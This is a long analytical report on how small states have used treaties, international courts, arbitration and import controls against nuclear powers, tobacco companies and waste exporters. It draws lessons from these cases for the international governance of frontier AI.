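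The United States hesitated because it could imagine wanting to threaten Libya, but not Uruguay. When it signed in 1996, it suspected Libya of building an underground chemical weapons plant. A White House official said that the promise would not limit American options if an African member attacked with weapons of mass destruction.

The table uses the dates in the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, a summary of the position at 1 December 2020.

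| Zone and year the treaty opened | Powers that had ratified the non-use promise | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967 | All five | Ratified 1971 |
| South Pacific, 1985 | Russia, China, France, Britain | Signed 1996 |
| South-East Asia, 1995 | None | Not signed |
| Africa, 1996 | Russia, China, France, Britain | Signed 1996 |
| Central Asia, 2006 | Russia, China, France, Britain | Signed 2014 |

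South-East Asian states asked more of the nuclear powers than the states in any other regional zone, and none of the powers has ratified their protocol. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The protocol would also bar the powers from firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it. Several of the powers operate submarines and warships in these waters, including in the South China Sea, where boundaries are disputed. Latin American states had dropped a similar demand, and five powers ratified their protocol.

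France followed the same pattern in the South Pacific. It signed the zone's protocols, including one against testing, in March 1996. It had carried out its last nuclear test in Polynesia two months earlier and had no further use for the test site.

### The 2017 ban treaty

Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the other members promised in return never to acquire nuclear weapons. By 2010, many of those members had concluded that the powers did not intend to disarm. The treaty's review conferences work by consensus, so the powers could block any stronger commitment.

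Norway, Mexico and Austria tried a different approach, borrowed from the campaign against landmines. In 2013 and 2014 they hosted three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, hospitals and harvests, rather than on military balance. At the end of the third, in Vienna, Austria launched a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, recalled the pledge in *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* (Fihn, 2022).

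Supporters took the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority could decide. The nuclear powers and almost all of their allies stayed away. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

Members of the 2017 treaty may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state that joins must take its weapons off operational status at once and then destroy them. In 2022 the members set a ten-year deadline for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, though no state has yet had to meet it.

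At the end of 2026 the treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Nearly all the parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and many also did so in a regional zone. America's allies remain outside the treaty because they rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reported that Germany attended the first meeting of parties as an observer and said that joining would conflict with its NATO membership.

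### The first review conference

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Forty-six states came as observers, up from the 31 reported by the Arms Control Association for the previous meeting in 2025.

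The conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the parties rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy" and called on all other states to join. They also made their scientific advisory group permanent. Consensus on such points is easy to reach for a treaty without nuclear-armed members. The NPT's review conference, which included the five recognised nuclear powers, had failed in May.

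The most practical decision was to have a UN-run programme match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer money or help. The parties postponed a trust fund that would have given such aid a regular source of money. The result begins to meet the standard set by BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), which had argued beforehand that aid to victims and the clean-up of test sites would be a key test of the treaty, and had warned against settling for procedure.

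Melissa Parke, who now leads ICAN, said the conference had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and the French National Assembly had voted to widen compensation for test victims. Given the timing, the conference may have hastened these decisions, but both followed long domestic campaigns, and in 2025 a French parliamentary inquiry had recommended changing the compensation rules. Neither decision affects the weapons Britain and France have now.

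### Arsenals and doctrine since 2017

The world has about 12,200 nuclear warheads (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*). In early 2017, a few months before the vote on the ban, the estimate was about 14,900. The total fell because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired, not because of the treaty. The number available for military use rose slightly, from roughly 9,400 in 2017 to 9,600 in early 2025. China's arsenal more than doubled over those years, from about 270 warheads to about 600.

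Nuclear policy has also moved away from the ban. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021, abandoning a plan to cut it to 180. Russia stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2023 and broadened its stated conditions for using them in 2024. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, points out that even Japan, which has long refused to let nuclear weapons onto its territory, is debating whether to relax that rule as the United States develops a new nuclear cruise missile.

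The war in Ukraine and China's rise explain most of this. The ban did not cause it, and there is no sign that the ban slowed it.

### Banks and pension funds

Supporters see more progress in finance. ICAN and PAX regularly count the financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapon makers. They found 338 in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. In January 2018, six months after the vote on the treaty, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in such companies, citing social and international changes. Other exclusions cannot be credited to the treaty. Norway's government pension fund, for example, had begun excluding nuclear weapon makers more than a decade earlier.

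Although the number of investors has fallen, the value of the shares and bonds in the count rose from about $477 billion in the January 2024 edition to about $514 billion a year later, partly because arms companies' share prices climbed. When one fund sells its shares, another buys them, so the company loses nothing directly. Divestment harms a company only if so many investors leave that raising new capital becomes expensive.

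Nuclear weapon makers can tolerate that better than most companies because governments pay for the work. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Textron stopped making cluster bombs when orders stopped coming, whereas Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman have decades of orders for new nuclear missiles.

Some investors are also returning to companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors said it would let some of its sustainable funds hold such companies if they supply the nuclear powers recognised under the NPT. The fund manager could thus use the NPT as a respectable reason to ignore the 2017 ban treaty.

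### The case for the ban and the case against

The ban's supporters expect nuclear weapons to lose legitimacy gradually, as chemical weapons did, until keeping them becomes politically damaging. They do not expect a nuclear power to join soon. They can point to the G20 leaders' declaration of November 2022, which called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Five months earlier, the ban's members had condemned all nuclear threats in similar terms. Six nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, including Russia, which accepted the sentence while at war in Ukraine. However, alarm at Russia's threats would probably have led to a similar statement without the ban, and the threats continued after the declaration.

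Opposition from the nuclear powers is better evidence that the ban matters to them. In 2016 the United States warned its NATO allies that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and with visits by American ships and aircraft, and urged them to vote against negotiations. In 2020 it wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty, asking them to withdraw. However, the United States was worried about losing its allies' cooperation, and so far no ally that relies on American nuclear weapons has joined.

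Critics reply that the treaty binds only states that had no nuclear weapons to give up. They add that any stigma will affect nuclear states unequally, because voters, journalists and pension savers can put pressure on the British and French governments but hardly on those of Russia or North Korea. A successful campaign might therefore disarm only one side. This serious objection also applies to frontier AI, since campaigners can pressure an American company much more easily than a Chinese one. The supporters' prediction of slow change could still come true, but they have not said how many years without disarmament would count against it.

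### Asking for a little and asking for everything

The two treaties differ most in what a nuclear power must give up. In its promise to Latin America, Washington ruled out something it did not plan to do, and it gained in return because members had agreed to keep Soviet missiles out. Under the ban, a nuclear power would have to give up the weapon its defence depends on while its rivals keep theirs. The ban offers nothing that could make up for that, and the humanitarian argument, however strong, does not make a government feel safer from its enemies.

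Limited requests also have a weakness, because nuclear powers are most willing to grant the ones that change the least. Latin America succeeded in making the small promise legally binding and leaving protocols open for the powers to join later. For AI, the comparable request would be a binding commitment on one narrow practice, with a procedure for extending it, rather than a demand that developers stop building their most capable models.

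At their review conference, the ban's members asked the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as AI enters command and early-warning systems. The United States, Britain and France had already committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in 2024. None of these statements is legally binding.

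## Court and arbitration cases involving small states

The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons does not bind any nuclear power, but a court applies law that already binds a state, so a lawsuit might reach a producer that will never sign a new treaty. Small and middle-sized states have sued nuclear powers and large polluters on this basis. Uruguay was instead the defendant, in a claim that a tobacco company brought over health warnings. All the other cases in this section went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague.

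### French nuclear tests, 1973–1974

From 1966 France tested nuclear weapons in the air above Polynesian atolls, and fallout reached Australia, New Zealand and the islands between. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had moved their tests underground after a 1963 treaty that France refused to sign. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop the atmospheric tests.

France refused to take part, arguing that the Court had no jurisdiction. In June 1973 the judges issued interim orders telling France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France began a new series the following month. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test zone with a cabinet minister on board.

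A year later the office of the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to test underground after that summer's series. He and his ministers repeated this in public over the next four months. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the ICJ held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France. Although nobody had signed anything and Australia had promised nothing in return, it was enough that the president had spoken publicly and, in the Court's view, meant to be bound. Since Australia now had what it wanted, the majority found no dispute left to decide and did not rule on whether atmospheric testing was illegal.

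Thomas Franck's article *Word Made Law* suggested that the Court held back because France might well have ignored a ruling against it, and because a majority of the judges might have found that no existing rule prohibited the tests.

France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests, but it carried out nearly 150 underground tests in Polynesia before it stopped in 1996. When President Chirac resumed testing in 1995 after a three-year pause, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

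The lawsuit was one of several pressures on France. French engineers had been preparing to test underground, which the president's office gave as the reason for the change, and unions in Australia and New Zealand were boycotting French ships and goods. The case probably hastened the move a little, but its clearer effect was to make France's stated plans legally binding. In January 1974, while the case was still pending, France also made itself harder to sue by withdrawing its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

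The same rule could bind a state whose president announced that no company in the country would release a certain kind of AI model. It would not cover a company's safety promises, because it applies only to statements made on a state's behalf. Government lawyers know the 1974 judgment well and word statements carefully to avoid its effect.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In the early 1990s the World Court Project, a network of doctors, lawyers and peace groups, persuaded governments to seek an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons from the International Court of Justice. The request did not need the nuclear powers' consent. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent the court a question in 1993, and the UN General Assembly sent a broader one in December 1994, asking whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

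In July 1996 the Court rejected the WHO's question because the agency's remit covered the health effects of nuclear weapons, not their legality. In reply to the General Assembly, the Court said that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven over this possible exception, and their president's casting vote settled the wording.

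In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. Nuclear powers could easily accept this, since most of them already described their weapons as a last resort. None changed its arsenal because of the opinion. National courts also gave it little force. In 1999 a Scottish judge, relying partly on the opinion, acquitted three women who had thrown equipment from a Trident research barge into a loch. Scotland's High Court ruled in 2001 that she had misunderstood the law.

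The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations. Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons put almost the same words in its preamble. But the Court's most influential remark was that states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other countries. Lawyers have relied on it ever since, and the Court based its 2025 climate opinion partly on it.

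### The Marshall Islands' nine cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. According to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, the islands' government filed nine cases at the ICJ on 24 April 2014, one against each nuclear-armed state. The government argued that all nine had broken the duty to negotiate disarmament that the Court had affirmed in 1996, and it did not ask for money.

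Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six, including the United States, did not agree to take part, so the cases against them did not proceed.

In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering disarmament. Its press release on *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) gives the reason as the "absence of a dispute". Under the majority's test, a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other state opposed its conduct. Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but it had not named Britain or explained what Britain had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president again had the casting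 vote.

The legal scholar Alvarez-Jimenez accused the Court of bowing to the nuclear states, and saw the same reluctance in the French case of 1974. The criticism has some force because the majority was thin and the disagreement was obvious. But the Marshall Islands could probably have avoided the problem by sending the United Kingdom a diplomatic note a few months before filing.

After the Marshall Islands lost the case, Britain made it much harder to bring another. In February 2017 it changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction to exclude any case about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part.

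States that wanted to sue over frontier AI would start from a worse position. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China's present government has never made such a commitment. A case against either country would have to rest on a treaty that lets parties take disputes to the Court, and no AI treaty contains such a provision.

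### Philip Morris against Uruguay

In 2008 and 2009 Uruguay required graphic health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of cigarette packets. It also allowed only one version of each brand, so shops could not sell both Marlboro Red and Marlboro Gold. Philip Morris filed a claim against these rules in 2010 under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Such treaties let foreign investors take a government to arbitration instead of suing in its courts. The company wanted Uruguay to repeal both rules and pay about $25 million in compensation, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), an American charity.

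Uruguay could have afforded the compensation, but the greater worry was paying legal fees for years against a company whose annual sales, including tobacco taxes, exceeded Uruguay's GDP. In 2010 officials in Montevideo discussed softening the rules to end the case. Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, offered help, and his foundation paid much of the cost of the defence, working with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The WHO also submitted evidence supporting the warnings.

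In July 2016, a three-member tribunal dismissed every claim in *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl* (2016), a case administered by ICSID, a World Bank centre. The tribunal accepted that a government may regulate to protect health without compensating investors for lost profits, provided it acts in good faith and the measures are proportionate and non-discriminatory. One arbitrator dissented on the rule that limited each brand to a single version.

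Philip Morris had also complained that Uruguay adopted the rules without studying whether they would work. The majority replied that a country with limited resources could rely on the evidence gathered under the WHO's tobacco treaty. This is probably the most useful part of the award for a small state that wants to regulate AI, because few such states can test a frontier model themselves and most would need to rely on tests by others.

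The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs, plus all the tribunal's fees, according to the ruling quoted in *ISDS Tobacco Litigation Costs* (2017). The $7 million covered about 70% of what Uruguay had spent, so the country still paid about $3 million despite winning completely. Philip Morris said it would not appeal and had never questioned Uruguay's right to protect public health, according to the International Bar Association's *Landmark ruling brings end to six-year battle*. The company followed the rules in Uruguay but kept selling cigarettes in different packaging elsewhere.

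Governments have since cited the Uruguayan award when foreign investors challenged their health or environmental rules. Its effect on tobacco policy is hard to separate from that of Australia's victory over Philip Morris in December 2015. New Zealand delayed a law requiring plain packets, without logos or brand colours, while Australia was defending a similar one. It passed the law two months after the Uruguayan award, but ministers had decided to go ahead before the award. Uruguay adopted plain packets in 2018.

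Paul Reichler, Uruguay's lead lawyer, warned that the result "doesn't show that all is well with ICSID". A government without a wealthy donor might have settled in 2010. In 2015, Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation set up a $4 million fund to help poorer countries defend their tobacco laws. No such fund exists for AI. A developer that had built a data centre in a small country could threaten a similar claim if the government later blocked its model, and the threat alone might be enough to make the government back down.

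### The 2025 climate opinion

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the ICJ. Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021, and in March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to request an advisory opinion. It asked what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are for states that cause significant harm. Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates* reports that 96 states and 11 international organisations took part in the proceedings, the most in any advisory case.

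The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, relying heavily on the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which is much older than climate law. In the 1941 Trail Smelter decision, arbitrators held Canada responsible for damage to farms in Washington State from a privately owned smelter's fumes, and they imposed controls on the smelter's operation. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The Court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines, and that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

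Under the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the duty applies when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. The risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and the greater the two together, the more a state has to do. By this reasoning, a low probability would not excuse inaction if the possible harm were enormous. The duty also applies when many states and companies contribute to the harm and nobody can work out each one's share.

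A state meets the duty by acting with due diligence, which requires a serious effort but not a guaranteed result. The Court said this requires laws, administrative procedures and a way of enforcing them. The rules must cover private as well as public operators, and the state must monitor whether they work. It must also seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. The requirements become stricter as knowledge improves, and judges may consider non-binding standards when deciding whether a state has done enough.

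A government may break international law by failing to regulate a company's emissions, even though those emissions are not automatically the government's own acts. The Court held that customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, applies alongside the climate treaties. It rejected large emitters' argument that the treaties contained all their obligations. The United States therefore kept its duty to prevent harm when it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

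Courts soon began to use the opinion. The European Court of Human Rights cited it in October 2025 when it set out how Norway must assess emissions from new oil fields, although Norway won that case. By September 2026 there were enough such rulings for the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development to publish a tracker, *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion from the Inter-American Court* (2026), which covers three recent climate opinions by international courts. Judges often cite international authorities for conclusions they would have reached anyway, so a citation does not show that the opinion decided the case.

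On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the opinion. Vanuatu proposed it with twelve partners, including Barbados, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026)). It passed by 141 votes to eight with 28 abstentions, with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those voting against (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026)). The Assembly called on all states to comply with the opinion (Le Moli, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026)).

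Vanuatu had to accept a weaker text to win those votes. According to Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026), the UN's follow-up process may not assess whether a country has complied or decide who is responsible for harm. No government forced a vote in 2023, when the Assembly was only asking a question, but opposition appeared once the answer might be used against particular countries.

No large emitter has yet changed its policy because of the opinion. It is too early to expect much after sixteen months, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction.

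### Could the General Assembly ask about AI?

A single government cannot request an ICJ opinion. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto there. UN agencies may ask only about matters within their own work. The WHO's request failed in 1996, which suggests that a broad question about AI from UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union might also fail. The General Assembly may ask about any legal question, and the UNU's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* shows that it has done so many times. Abstentions do not count, so a coalition needs only more votes in favour than against.

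| Subject of the request | Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Months until the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 | 19 |
| Israel's wall in the West Bank | 2003 | 90 | 8 | 74 | 7 |
| Kosovo's independence | 2008 | 77 | 6 | 74 | 21 |
| Chagos Islands | 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| Climate change | 2023 | no vote | | | 28 |

In 1994, fewer than 80 votes were enough for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, Britain and France. States without AI labs have far more votes than that, but the United States could persuade many of them to abstain, particularly those that depend on American models or chips.

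States in the Americas have an easier route, because a single government can ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion. Argentina did this in January 2023 and obtained the court's *Advisory Opinion 31 of 2025* (2025), on care as a human right. The United States has never ratified the convention that the court interprets, so such an opinion would have little influence in Washington.

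The wording of the question would matter a great deal. In 1994 the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons "in any circumstance", and the judges could not reach a conclusion about the most extreme one. The climate question was easier to answer because it asked what states' existing obligations were. A question on AI could similarly ask what a state must do to prevent serious harm abroad from AI models that companies develop on its territory, and what the consequences are if it fails. Asking whether anyone may lawfully build such models would risk another deadlock.

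It is uncertain whether the duty to prevent harm extends to AI. In the climate opinion, the Court described a duty to protect the environment, which might cover an engineered pathogen that crossed a border but would not cover an attack on a hospital's computers. For such an attack, a coalition would have to rely on the more general rule from the Albanian case, which concerned the rights of other states rather than pollution.

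Governments disagree about how far that rule applies to computers. UN member states have adopted a voluntary norm that a country should not knowingly let its territory be used for harmful cyber operations. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026) considers what the climate opinion means for the debate. The United States would probably say that no binding rule exists for digital harm and could cite the voluntary norm as proof. Coco and Dias (2023), in *'Handle with Care'*, take the broader view that states have due diligence obligations in the use of AI.

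Human rights law offers another argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life covers any serious threat, whatever its source, including a model that escapes human control. It adds that a state is responsible when such a threat arises on its territory and kills people elsewhere, an idea the Inter-American Court has applied to environmental damage. The paper overstates how clearly these duties extend to AI. The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty protects people outside its territory, and China has signed that treaty but never ratified it.

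If the Court did find a duty, it would fit American and Chinese developers quite well, because they are private operators under a state's jurisdiction, like the smelter at Trail. Their governments would need laws on dangerous models, along with inspectors and some means of enforcement. Luo (2026) suggests supervising the supply of computing power as one way for a state to show due diligence over hostile AI operations short of armed force. States without AI labs could also influence what the duty requires, because the Court takes non-binding standards into account. A testing standard that 100 governments had endorsed would help to show what a careful state does.

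The judges would have more trouble with the evidence on AI than on climate, where they could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings governments had approved for decades. The UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it has no comparable record, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. The Court can also be slow. If the Assembly sent a question in December 2027 and the judges took as long as they did over climate, they would answer in April 2030.

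An opinion would not by itself compensate anyone for damage. In 2025 the Court declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as part of the law between states, so a victim would have to prove that a government had broken its duty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) instead examines the compensation funds and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) used for vaccines and nuclear power. Such a scheme would need the producers' agreement, which the paper acknowledges is hard to get because they are rivals.

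No government appears to have proposed an ICJ opinion on frontier AI. The nearest suggestion comes from The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. They want a country to ask, through the General Assembly, for the International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, often takes many years to draft a text. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Both proposals depend on producer states accepting new rules, whereas a coalition could obtain an ICJ opinion without their agreement.

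The dispute over the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean is the strongest evidence that an advisory opinion can move a powerful state. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain's rule there was unlawful and should end. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding. In 2021, however, an international maritime tribunal treated the opinion as settling that the islands belonged to Mauritius, and in May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand them over. Britain's concession was limited, because the treaty would let it keep the military base on the largest island for 99 years. To follow an opinion on AI, the United States and China would have to restrain an industry they both regard as vital.

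## Import controls on toxic waste and modified crops

A country that cannot take a producer to court can still refuse the product at its border. But if the country is small and poor, its refusal may only send the cargo to a neighbour. African governments therefore tried to refuse imports together, first of toxic waste and later of genetically modified crops.

### Koko and the demand for a ban

In the 1980s, stricter rules made hazardous waste expensive to dispose of in Europe and North America. Treating a tonne there could cost hundreds of dollars. Brokers could bury it in Africa for $50 or less, and they offered contracts to poor governments. Guinea-Bissau considered one worth about $600 million, several times its annual national income, before protests ended the talks.

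According to the Environment & Society Portal, in May 1988 the authorities found more than 2,000 drums of Italian chemical waste in Koko, a fishing village in southern Nigeria. The drums were in the yard of a farmer who did not know what they held. The dealer had described the waste as fertiliser, reports the UN's environment agency, UNEP. The drums leaked into the soil and groundwater, and villagers fell ill.

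Nigeria withdrew its ambassador from Rome and seized an Italian ship. Italy then sent two ships to collect the waste, but Italian port towns did not want it either. Residents of Manfredonia went on strike for weeks to keep one ship out, and no port accepted the ship until April 1989. By then Italy had ordered companies to keep records of the hazardous waste they produced and where it went. Nigeria's retaliation got the waste removed, but protests in Italy probably did more to change Italian law.

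Also in May 1988, ministers of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, declared such dumping "a crime against Africa and the African people" in *Dumping of Nuclear and Industrial Wastes in Africa* (1988). They told member governments that had signed or were negotiating waste contracts to stop. The resolution does not mention Koko. Many African countries were already calling for a ban when the drums were found, according to Olsen and Princen in *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, though the discovery gave the treaty negotiations new urgency.

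### Consent instead of prohibition

Governments were by then drafting a global treaty on hazardous waste. African states wanted to ban the trade everywhere, while industrialised countries wanted to regulate it (Yang, *Trade for the Environment*, 2020). In February 1989 the OAU objected that the draft would merely control shipments, and asked its members to keep a common position (*Resolution on Global Convention for the Control of Trans-boundary Movement*, 1989). They did, but the industrialised countries got most of what they wanted. The Basel Convention, which governments adopted that March, rests on prior informed consent, which allows an export only after the importing state has been notified and has agreed.

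The exporting state, or the company through that state, must first send the importing country and any transit countries a written notice describing the waste and its destination. The importing government may accept, refuse, set conditions or ask for more information. The exporting state must not let the shipment leave until the importing government agrees in writing and confirms that a contract for safe disposal exists. If an exporter breaks these rules, its government must ensure that the waste comes back. A country may also ban hazardous waste imports altogether, and other members must then stop their companies from sending it any.

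African governments jointly withheld their signatures. In July 1989 the OAU's *Resolution on Global Convention for the Control of Transboundary Movement* (1989) also set out plans for African states to seek an export ban in their trade and aid talks with the European Community and to write their own treaty.

The first plan worked within months. In the Lomé IV agreement of December 1989, the European Community promised to prohibit exports of hazardous and radioactive waste to nearly 70 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, and those states promised in return to refuse such waste from anywhere. This is the clearest case of African pressure changing the law of the countries that produced the waste. The Community was negotiating a wider agreement with these governments and, after Koko, had little wish to defend an embarrassing trade that earned it only small profits.

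The African treaty, the Bamako Convention, followed in January 1991. It forbids all imports of hazardous waste into member states and makes violations a crime. According to the Basel Action Network's *Bamako Convention*, the treaty also covers radioactive waste, which Basel leaves out, and products that a government has banned or withdrawn for health or environmental reasons. Enforcement has been much weaker than the text. The convention entered into force in 1998, but its members did not hold their first conference until 2013. In early 2018 it had 25 parties, not including Nigeria.

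African states and other developing countries also kept pressing for a ban under the Basel Convention. In March 1994 its 64 members agreed unanimously to end hazardous waste exports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to countries outside it. Exports for disposal had to stop at once and exports for recycling by the end of 1997, according to Montgomery's *Banning Waste Exports*. To make the decision legally binding, the members adopted it as the Ban Amendment in 1995.

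Members then disagreed for years about how many ratifications the amendment needed. It entered into force on 5 December 2019, after Croatia ratified it (Basel Convention, *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts*, 2019). It binds only the members that have accepted it (Basel Convention, *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*). In 2019, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, India and Brazil had not accepted it (Agence Europe, *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries*). The European Union had applied the ban in its own law since 1998.

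### Whether the waste stopped moving

World trade in waste and scrap grew nearly fivefold between 1992 and 2008, from 45 million tonnes to 221 million. Most other trade grew too, so the rise does not prove the rules failed. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort*, tried to isolate the treaty's effect using customs records of 60 kinds of waste traded among 124 countries. They compared shipments between each pair of countries before and after one of them ratified, allowing for anything else that changed in either country that year.

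The Basel Convention made almost no difference to the amount of waste moving between countries. A rich country's exports to poorer countries did not fall measurably after it ratified the Ban Amendment. There was also no sign that exporters were evading the ban by sending waste through rich countries that had not ratified it.

Kellenberg and Levinson found one exception in a narrower group of 20 highly hazardous kinds of waste, where shipments from rich countries were 44% lower once the poorer importing country had ratified the ban. They wonder why a country would need a treaty to refuse imports. A likely reason is that the treaty obliges officials in the exporting country to help enforce the refusal, which is valuable to a government with few inspectors. Still, this is one positive result among many estimates, and customs records do not capture waste disguised as fertiliser.

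Prior informed consent seems to have modestly reduced trade in chemicals. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 applies the same rule to certain pesticides and industrial chemicals, and trade in them from OECD to non-OECD countries fell by about 7% when the exporting country ratified the convention.

Yang calculates that 87% of the reported trade in hazardous waste takes place between industrialised countries, many of which specialise in treating particular materials. But the records are least reliable in the countries where the danger is greatest, since many of the poorest countries have no legal definition of hazardous waste and cannot inspect what arrives.

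In August 2006, a local contractor dumped more than 500 cubic metres of toxic waste around Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, even though the country belonged to both the Basel and Bamako conventions. The trading company Trafigura had first tried to unload the waste from a tanker, the *Probo Koala*, in Amsterdam, but the treatment firm there raised its price, and the ship took the waste to Abidjan. UNEP reports that the waste killed 17 people and poisoned thousands, though Trafigura disputes that it could have caused deaths. A Dutch court later fined Trafigura €1 million for illegally exporting the waste and concealing how dangerous it was.

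A large importer such as China can do much more. In 2017 it announced an import ban on 24 kinds of solid waste, including many plastics and unsorted paper. Recyclable waste soon piled up in the United States, Australia and Europe, and some exporting countries had to rethink how they produced and sorted it. Much of the rest went elsewhere in Asia until Thailand, Malaysia and India also restricted imports. No African country bought enough foreign waste for its refusal to have such an effect.

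### Broken televisions declared as used goods

For electronic waste, the main problem is relabelling. Many Nigerians want to buy working second-hand televisions, which are ordinary products, but broken ones are waste, and exporting them to Nigeria is illegal under the Basel Convention. Exporters can label broken televisions as working ones because the two look the same in a container.

*Person in the Port Project*, by Odeyingbo, Nnorom and Deubzer, describes inspections at the two main ports of Lagos in 2015 and 2016. About 60,000 tonnes of used electronics arrived each year, 77% of it from ports in the European Union. More than two-thirds came packed inside used cars, vans and lorries that were driven off the ships. The inspectors had time for only basic tests, which they ran on 760 devices from containers. At least 19% did not work, rising to 55% for flat-screen televisions.

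The team estimated that at least 15,600 tonnes of equipment a year, about a quarter of the total by weight, was broken. The figure is rough because nobody could test the equipment inside the vehicles. No exporter or importer faced a penalty in any of the cases the team inspected.

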